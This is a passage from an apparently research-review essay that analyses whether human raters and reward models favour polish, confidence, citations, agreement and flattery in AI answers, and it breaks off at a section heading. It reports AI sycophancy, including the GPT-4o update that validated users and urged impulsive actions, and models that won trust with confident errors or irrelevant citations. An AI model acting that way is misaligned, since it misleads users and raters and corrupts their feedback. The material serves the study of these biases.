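The study can't show that polish made people believe the false summaries, because every summary was polished. The researchers also excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics. Someone who knows little about Chinese history has no obvious way to recognize an invented dynasty, even in a badly written summary.

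The comparison between true and false text has a further problem. Each topic appeared in only some combinations of label and accuracy:

| Group | Silk | Matcha | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False, no label | True, "Made with AI" label | True, evidence panel |
| 2 | True, "Made with AI" label | False, evidence panel | True, no label |
| 3 | True, evidence panel | False, no label | False, "Made with AI" label |

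All the unlabeled true summaries were about quantum computing, while the unlabeled false ones were about silk or matcha. Participants may have found quantum computing harder to believe or understand, which would have lowered the ratings of the true text. If so, the comparison could have hidden some ability to recognize accurate information.

The sample was also small. If the three groups were equal in size, the unlabeled comparison used only 27 ratings of true text and 54 of false text. A rough calculation from the reported effect size gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the data are compatible with a true advantage of about half a point for accurate summaries, even before any adjustment for topic.

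The evidence panel, which displayed how many of a summary's claims had been verified, produced a much larger difference. Participants gave true summaries an average of 8.08 and false ones 3.93. The researchers had set the panel to be correct every time, so the result shows how people respond to reliable evidence about accuracy, but not whether they would notice if the panel were wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true and false summaries again covered different topics, which is a limitation.

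Participants in this experiment rated truth and did not choose between two answers. A rater comparing an account of an invented dynasty with an account of a real one might notice that they conflict and look them up. The result still matters for raters working outside their expertise, because it suggests that false answers won't always sound false to them.

### Packing in factual claims

Long answers can also make more factual claims, which may be persuasive even when some of them are wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models. The models changed more minds when their messages contained more factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

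This shows that a conversation can become more convincing as it becomes less accurate, which is a problem if raters take a large number of specific claims as a sign of quality. It doesn't show that the false claims did the persuading. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of well-supported ones and add weaker ones, while the accurate claims still account for most of the persuasion.

Persuasion and preference are different outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, or how much people's opinions on an issue changed. Someone can prefer a detailed answer about tax policy without changing their view of the policy. A one-sided answer may also change a rater's opinion but lose to a more balanced one because the rater wanted both sides.

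Making more claims could persuade people in a political conversation because each new fact is another possible reason to change their minds. When raters compare answers, a dense answer may instead win because it looks well researched, or lose because the user asked for something brief. To test whether raters reward density in place of accuracy, researchers could add plausible but false details to a correct answer, cut uninformative words to keep its length the same, and see whether it wins more often.

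## Do raters reward confidence, technical language and citations?

Checking a fact takes work, so raters may instead judge a claim by how confident or expert it sounds, or by whether it has a source. Several experiments show that people are more likely to believe confident answers. There is little evidence that technical language misleads them. Ordinary users and trained researchers seem to react differently to citations that don't support the answer.

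### Hidden instructions to sound confident

Hosking and colleagues ran an early experiment on confidence and technical language. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the tone. One instruction asked for an assertive response, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", and another for a cautious one, as if the model were unfamiliar with it. A third asked for simple words, as if talking to a child, and a fourth for long words and technical terms, as if from an expert. Baseline responses had none of these instructions.

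The models produced 1,500 responses. One group of crowdworkers scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and how complex each response was. The second group was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and earned 60 pence for each pair of responses. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

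The researchers themselves then checked a sample of the responses for errors. The table shows how often each group marked a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. Crowdworkers also marked 2.6% of assertive responses and 8.5% of cautious ones as misrepresenting information from the prompt, while the researchers found this error in 19.3% and 14.6%.

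The researchers acted as their own experts, which is a weakness because they knew what they expected to find. They don't report whether they could see which instruction had produced each response, and an assertive tone is easy to recognize anyway. If they searched the assertive responses harder for errors, they would have made the crowdworkers look worse than they were. Their sample was also small. The percentages correspond to 14 factual errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, and this difference could be due to chance.

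However, the crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones, and that figure doesn't depend on the researchers' judgment. For the crowdworkers to be right, the assertive responses would have to contain about a third as many errors as the cautious ones, and the researchers' check would have to be badly wrong.

It is less clear why tone had this effect. Confident wording may have made false claims more believable, or the cautious responses may have made a bad impression that led crowdworkers to suspect errors. Another part of the study supports the second explanation. Crowdworkers were more likely to mark a response as factually wrong and self-contradictory when it belonged to a different prompt, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make its facts false. The cautious responses also had the lowest quality scores.

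### Does confidence make an answer seem better?

A crowdworker who misses an error in an answer might still prefer another answer, so the effect on ratings of overall quality needs separate evidence. The 0.68 correlation between assertiveness and quality is partly due to the wording of the question. It asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, whatever its tone.

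The hidden instructions are better evidence about causation, because the researchers chose the tone. Telling a model to be assertive raised its quality scores only slightly, while telling it to be cautious lowered them more clearly. But some of the cautious responses deserved their low scores because they were unhelpful, whatever their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that confidence hides errors from raters than that raters like confidence for its own sake.

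Hidden errors still affect preference judgments because raters can't penalize what they haven't noticed. Even the errors they notice may have little effect on their ratings. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors that crowdworkers marked lowered the overall score much less than refusals did.

### Answers that admit doubt

A cleaner test changes only how sure an answer sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The answers came from three older models and began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some had a long explanation, some a short one and some none.

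People thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its wording was more confident, whichever model had written it. The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, but participants had no way of knowing this. They also knew too little to judge most of the answers. In the multiple-choice tests, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

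Someone in this position can reasonably rely on expressions of confidence if they usually match the answer's accuracy. The models had the information needed to make them match. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 59% to 60%. When the researchers analyzed only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people separated right answers from wrong ones better, though their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

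Participants in this experiment used the length of an explanation as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust an answer. Long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) raised their confidence more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones raised it more than none. But they told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (54%) than with none (57%).

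Models may also hedge in the wrong places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of choosing where an AI partner should express doubt. When researchers placed hedges only on the turns where the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns, compared with 59% without hedging. Their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (74%, compared with 79% without hedging). When the hedges followed the AI's own measure of uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns. Acceptance then dropped by about 16 percentage points on the wrong turns that the AI had flagged and by about 18 points on correct turns. Neither drop was significant, and the hedges did not help people tell correct turns from wrong ones.

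Studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether displaying uncertainty visually lowers trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested AI-generated search answers on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Highlighting passages by the AI's certainty reduced trust, and the reduction was larger when only low-certainty passages were highlighted, in orange, than when high-certainty passages were also highlighted, in green. Li and Aral conclude that revealing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. But no group saw only the green highlighting, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of high confidence.

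An exploratory analysis in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), however, found that people were least confident in an AI's answers when they saw no information about uncertainty (3.24 out of 5) and most confident when they saw how uncertain individual relations within the answer were (3.52). This display revealed more of the AI's reasoning, which may have reassured people. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could increase trust and satisfaction as well as accuracy.

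People don't always dislike doubt, and they may interpret it differently. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people vary widely in what they think a phrase such as "very confident" means. One rater might see a hedge as honesty, and another as a sign that the model doesn't know the subject. None of these experiments on doubt asked people to choose between a hedged answer and a confident one. Raters who think the confident answer is more likely to be correct will usually choose it, but some may prefer the answer that warns them to check.

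Trusting a confident answer is a sensible shortcut only when the confidence reflects the evidence. Hosking and colleagues produced a confident tone with a one-line instruction, and their own check suggests that the confident answers contained more errors. Raters who see only the finished answer can't tell whether its confidence comes from the evidence or from an instruction.

### Does technical language impress raters?

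Technical language didn't hide factual errors from the crowdworkers the way confidence did. They marked errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was therefore narrower for complex responses (about 14 percentage points) than for simple ones (about 20). It should have been wider if technical language had made the crowdworkers miss more errors.

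Complex language may also have hidden repetition. The researchers marked 15.2% of the complex responses as repetitive, while the crowdworkers marked only 3.2%. Readers may be less likely to notice a repeated point when it is written in unfamiliar words.

Ratings of complexity correlated at 0.53 with ratings of quality, but this is weak evidence that technical terms impress raters. Responses in simple language also came across as less assertive, so part of the correlation may be due to confidence. Instructing the model to write in complex language raised quality scores slightly, but the instruction also told it to answer like an expert, which could have changed the content as well as the style. The instruction to write in simple language asked for language suited to a child, and adults might reasonably prefer not to be addressed that way.

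Bharadwaj and colleagues created counterfactual pairs that come closer to testing jargon alone. One sample answer says exercise helps people maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis", which is less informative to most readers. The human judges chose jargon versions much less often than reward models did.

Specialists can have good reason to value technical terms, because the exact name of a method is useful to a researcher. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. They examined 200 votes in which o3, the site's top-ranked model, faced other leading models. They listed professional and precise terminology among o3's four main strengths, along with more detail about the papers it cited, better organization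 and broader coverage, so we can't tell from these votes how much the terminology mattered.

Overall, these studies don't show that technical language works as a misleading shortcut. They also don't test the main prediction, because none of them measured whether raters knew the terms. Familiar terms could still raise an answer's ratings while unfamiliar ones lower them, and the two effects would partly cancel out when averaged over all raters.

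### Citations that few people check

A citation can make an answer seem more reliable even to people who never look at the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were up to three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see its web address. Some participants received relevant addresses, while others received random ones taken from other people's questions.

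Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so having a citation seemed to matter more than having several.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their regression only weakly supports this. Having any citation added 0.39 points and having random ones subtracted 0.27, so the net gain from random citations was about 0.13 points. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true gain could easily be zero. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

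The penalty for random citations is hard to explain, because participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10%. On the rest, random and relevant citations looked identical. For checking alone to produce an average penalty of 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But answers with random citations still averaged 7.55 when participants checked them, which was not significantly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Much of the penalty is probably due to chance differences between the groups. If so, the averages for all cited answers are the better guide, and they suggest that citation numbers raised trust by about 0.4 points, mostly among people who didn't check the citations.

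People who checked a citation also reported less trust in the answer. Ding and colleagues favor the explanation that people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt, rather than that checking reduced their trust. Participants who had checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less, which would be surprising if they had noticed that the source was irrelevant.

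Li and Aral provide stronger evidence because their sample was much larger. Adding references to AI-generated search answers increased trust, and invalid or made-up references increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. However, references significantly increased trust on only three of the nine topics, including inflation and jobs replaced by AI, and not on topics such as vaccines and gun control.

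Trusting an unread citation can be reasonable, because a writer who expects readers to check the sources has a reason to choose them carefully. But this holds only if enough people check and penalize bad citations. When few people check, a model can gain trust by adding references that don't support its claims.

### Votes for cited answers

Trust ratings don't show which answer a rater would choose. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes from visitors who compared answers by AI models, nearly all of which could search the web. Answers with more citations won more often. In a Bradley–Terry regression with style features, the coefficient on citation count was 0.209, which means that a one-standard-deviation advantage in citations would raise an otherwise equal answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

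The researchers then had a language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and decide whether each page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. SciArena did a similar analysis of its own votes but counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
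| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | (as above) |

Search Arena's visitors seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway visitors. The figures fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that visitors simply wanted more claims. An answer that makes more sourced claims will tend to have more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones, so both kinds would appear to win votes.

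The similar weights could also have arisen even if some voters checked the citations. Suppose that 90% of voters reward an irrelevant citation as much as a supporting one, with a weight of 0.29, and the other 10% check it and penalize it by the same amount. The average weight would be about 0.9 × 0.29 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.23. With 800 conversations, each estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the study could not reliably distinguish 0.23 from 0.27 or 0.29.

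Even a visitor who opened the source might not notice the problem, because some of the citations labeled irrelevant were to pages on a related subject or were attached to claims that differed only subtly from the page. Spotting these mismatches requires careful reading, unlike spotting a link to an unrelated page.

Visitors did seem to respond to the kind of source cited. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, after adjustment for the number of citations. These preferences may have been sensible. In one example, a visitor asked about sports news and preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information, to one that cited Wikipedia. The visitor could have chosen that answer for its content without paying attention to the source's name.

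### Why researchers judged citations differently

SciArena's raters favored citations that supported the claim and penalized those that didn't. The site initially recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. They knew enough to recognize a misused paper and were used to caring about it in their own work. Zhao and colleagues contrast the raters' preference with Search Arena, where the quality of attribution seemed to make no difference.

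The two sites differ in more than their raters' expertise, however. On SciArena, both models received the same excerpts from scientific papers, and the site removed most formatting from their answers. SciArena's raters also showed less preference for long answers than Search Arena's did. SciArena's analysis combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the negative weight might come mainly from the contradicting ones. A researcher could also penalize a claim they already knew was false, without noticing that the citation failed to support it. Testing whether expertise explains the contrast would require both groups to judge the same answers, with relevant sources randomly replaced by irrelevant ones.

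In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) later analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which the researchers had chosen a clear winner. They adjusted for length, for how much unique content each answer had and for which models wrote the answers. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the diversity of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

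The second result seems to conflict with the small positive weight that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations, but the two analyses ask different questions. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of log₂ 4 = 2. If it cites each paper three times, it has 12 citations but its diversity is still 2. The regression compares answers with the same diversity, so the negative effect of extra citations largely reflects citing the same sources repeatedly. Citing a new paper usually raises both the number of citations and the diversity, so the result doesn't imply that adding one would make an answer less popular.

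Raters have good reason to dislike repeated citations, which interrupt the text without giving the reader anywhere new to look. They also have good reason to prefer varied sources if the sources are relevant, because a claim is usually better supported when it doesn't depend on one paper. But raters could also use variety as a shortcut for judging quality. They had access to the sources but may not have read them, and they could see that an answer cited many different papers without opening any.

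Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. Greater diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, and more citations lowered it by 6.5. Some answers had numbered citations with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points. Raters can spot a missing reference without reading any papers, and they are right to object to it because it leaves them no source to check.

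## Do raters reward agreement, praise and warmth?

In experiments, people rate an AI higher when it takes their side than when it tells them they are wrong. Open flattery seems less popular and goes with lower trust. But most of these experiments asked people about their own opinions or conflicts, while paid raters often judge answers to someone else's prompt.

### Four cues and three mechanisms

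When a manager complains to a chatbot that a colleague missed a deadline, the chatbot can agree that the colleague was at fault, praise the manager ("You clearly care about your team"), sound warm ("That must be frustrating") or add exclamation marks and emoji. Answers often combine these features, and many studies test several of them together as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

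Praise and warmth could influence raters through liking, as in Chaiken's experiments with likable and unlikable speakers. Raters follow the peripheral route when they trust an answer because they like its tone, without thinking much about its content. Praise, enthusiasm and emoji could also influence raters through mood, if they feel good after reading an answer and take the feeling as a sign of quality. This effect is also peripheral, unless the good mood makes them read the content closely but too generously.

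Agreement could appeal to raters because it matches their prior beliefs, an effect that is harder to classify. A rater who skims two answers and picks the one on their own side is applying a simple rule. But disagreement can also make a rater read closely and look for flaws they would have overlooked in an answer they liked. This second effect isn't peripheral, because the rater is thinking carefully, though with bias.

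Favoring agreement can also be sensible. If a rater is right about a certain kind of yes-or-no question 70% of the time and knows nothing else about two conflicting answers, choosing the one that matches their own view will be correct 70% of the time.

Agreement needs a different test from the other cues because turning disagreement into agreement changes an answer's claims, whereas deleting praise or emoji does not. To test agreement, researchers can keep the answer the same and change the opinion stated in the prompt.

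### Agreement in records of past choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was an early attempt to find out whether human raters reward agreement. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression estimated the effect of each feature on the crowdworkers' choices, with the others held constant.

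Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis didn't distinguish agreement with true beliefs, which raters should reward, from agreement with false ones.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction for HH-RLHF and two other datasets. They kept examples in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

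| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In all three, the gap in favor of agreement was larger for valid factual claims than for claims overall, so part of the preference is for answers that agree with users who are right. On Arena, however, visitors also favored answers that validated mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, by a troubling 23.4 points.

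These gaps are raw differences and could reflect other features of agreeable answers, such as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that length and sycophancy are linked in language models' responses.

### Convincing arguments for false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between correct and sycophantic answers. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each comparison, one answer corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other argued for the misconception. Five crowdworkers judged each pair.

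The crowdworkers usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. For the hardest misconceptions, the average crowdworker chose the sycophantic answer more than 35% of the time.

This figure is weak evidence about whether raters reward agreement. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers had told them not to check facts. The task mainly tested whether they could see through a false argument. The researchers made that difficult by telling a model to write subtly deceptive paragraphs, then using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Some of the supposed misconceptions were also debatable. The hardest group included the claim that the Weight Watchers program is "sensible and long-standing", which a crowdworker could reasonably accept.

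### Taking the user's side in a conflict

The clearest experimental evidence comes from studies of advice about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* (2026) added a third. All three were preregistered.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that other users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that sided with either them or the other users. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

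The table shows how many points higher participants rated the sycophantic AI. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of response | Trust in its competence | Trust in its morals | Likely to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying stated source | 801 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
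| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic AI 9% to 15% higher in quality than the other AI. They described the two as objective or fair about equally often, so many apparently mistook the sycophantic AI's agreement for impartial judgment.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral condition. People may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being supported. In the live chats, the disapproving AI also took its position regardless of what the participant had done, so participants who had behaved well had good reason to rate its advice poorly.

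In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They rated the sycophantic AI higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), but not significantly higher for information (d = 0.07).

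In another experiment, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all given the same instructions on tone. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that their chosen AI understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

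These reasons suggest that many people knowingly chose a pleasant conversation, which would be a matter of taste rather than a misjudgment of quality. Cheng and colleagues' participants do seem to have misjudged quality, since they rated the sycophantic advice itself as better.

Making an assistant more agreeable than it already is may not raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. People rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two versions told to be more sycophantic scored no better than the default.

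The default version already matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks, so it may have been as agreeable as people wanted. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower because of how it disagreed.

### Praise and warmth on their own

Cheng and colleagues tested warmth separately from agreement in their first imagined-conflict experiment. Half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. Siding with the user clearly affected rated quality, but the friendly tone had no significant effect on it. Tone significantly affected only trust in the AI's morals, and friendliness raised that trust less when the reply was sycophantic.

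Records of past choices provide stronger evidence that raters reward warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. *ELEPHANT* treats validation as a form of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this measure flags any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even at the start of an answer that goes on to disagree. The finding is therefore better evidence that people like warmth than that they want an AI to accept their framing.

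Praise can backfire if it sounds insincere. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates people's impressions of a chatbot into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. Trust was lower when people found the chatbot more obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and higher when they found it more excited (0.24 and 0.25). Trust was essentially unrelated to uncritical agreement. It is unclear whether fawning reduces trust, because people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to call its compliments fawning.

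The amount of validation may also matter. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell when replies became sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the AI was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic or manipulative.

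These results seem to conflict with the higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found. The results may differ because their sycophantic AI gave reasons why the user was right, which can look like a fair assessment, whereas repeated compliments are easy to recognize as flattery. If so, consistency with what people already believe is a better explanation than liking for the effect of taking the user's side.

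### Enthusiasm and emoji on Arena

In 2025, Arena added tone and emoji to its regression on visitors' votes. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative (e.g. angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative.

Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors had asked to be insulted ("Roast me") and rewarded the model that did it. In those cases the tone was part of the request, so it wasn't a superficial cue.

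The data are observational, as Arena points out, so enthusiastic answers may have been better in other ways. For example, a refusal is more likely to sound neutral than very positive. Arena reports that positive tone still had a strong effect when the regression included only tone and emoji. But that regression left out formatting, which makes the estimate less reliable because cheerful answers may also contain more lists and bold text.

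The evidence on emoji is even weaker. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after Arena adjusted for style, tone and emoji together, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall was due to emoji. A site could easily test the effect of emoji by removing them from a random half of the answers and leaving the words unchanged.

### The GPT-4o update

User approval contributed to a well-known failure of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

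OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably increased the sycophancy. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

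Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because a small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI didn't estimate how much the thumbs data contributed, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the agreement, the praise or the tone. The case makes it plausible that training on users' approval increases sycophancy. But users rate one response without seeing an alternative, so the case can't show how strongly raters comparing two answers would favor sycophancy.

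### Would a bystander react as strongly?

Many paid raters judge prompts they didn't write. Their own views and feelings are less involved, so they should reward agreement and praise less than users do. A compliment to the user doesn't flatter these raters, and they may find it easier to recognize as insincere. They also have no reason to defend the user's opinion unless they share it. Warmth should lose less of its effect, because anyone can find a friendly answer pleasant to read.

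The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied give this some support. Arena's voters were real users, while HH-RLHF's raters were crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the requests. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of agreeable answers was 23.4 points on Arena and only 3.4 in HH-RLHF. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Real users may defend their views more strongly when the claim matters more, while crowdworkers playing a role may take more care.

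However, the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, and the two datasets contain different prompts and answers. Raters who judged Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs hadn't written the prompts, and they showed little preference for sycophancy.

In the experiments on personal conflicts, however, people apparently did not need a real stake in the conflict to reward agreement. Siding with the user raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points among people who imagined the conflict, and by 0.46 among people discussing their own. But the first group read a single reply, while the second had a long conversation. The researchers had also asked the first group to take the user's perspective, which a bystander might not do.

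Paid raters may fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's contractors start by summarizing what each user seems to want, so they may react more as the user would.

An experiment could have users write prompts that state an opinion, then show the same agreeing and disagreeing answers to the users and to two groups of bystanders. One group would choose the better answer, and the other would imagine being the user before choosing. The researchers would record the bystanders' opinions beforehand. If bystanders who share the user's opinion favor the agreeing answer as strongly as the user does, prior belief is enough to explain the effect. If only users and people imagining themselves as users favor it, the effect depends on taking the matter personally. In that case, the wording of the rating instructions could change how much sycophancy a model learns.

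## Do reward models learn these preferences from raters?

Reward models often favor superficial cues, but raters aren't always the source. In controlled comparisons, people and reward models both favored lists, but the models were far more likely than people to favor padded or technical answers. Training can create a bias that the labels don't contain. In addition, most of the labels in one widely used dataset came from other AI models rather than human raters.

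### Four explanations

Suppose a reward model gives a higher score to the longer of two equally good answers. The simplest explanation is that raters like long answers and the model learned this from their choices. Another is that raters cared only about quality, but the better answers in the data were usually longer, and the model learned to score length because it is easier to detect than accuracy.

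Training may also turn a slight preference among raters, such as one for long answers, into a strong one. Finally, the labels may have come from another AI model that already had the bias. Several of these explanations can be true of the same reward model, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | How people judge counterfactual pairs | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have the bias | They favor the cue about as much as the model does | A model trained on the choices of raters without the bias doesn't develop it |
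| The cue tracks quality in the data | They show no preference for it | The bias disappears when better answers no longer have more of the cue |
| Training exaggerates a small tilt | They favor it slightly | The model's preference is out of proportion to the tilt in the labels |
| Other models supplied the labels | They may favor it, reject it or ignore it | The bias disappears when people relabel the same pairs |

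A reward model can seem to exaggerate raters' preferences even when it has learned them accurately, because it gives the same score every time, while people's choices vary. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a reward model that learned this perfectly would score the longer answer about 0.2 higher in every pair, since σ(0.2) is about 0.55. A researcher who counted only which answer scored higher would record a preference of 100%. It is safer to test whether the model favors the same cues as raters than how strongly it favors them, because an accurate model shouldn't favor a cue that raters usually reject.

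### People and models on the same pairs

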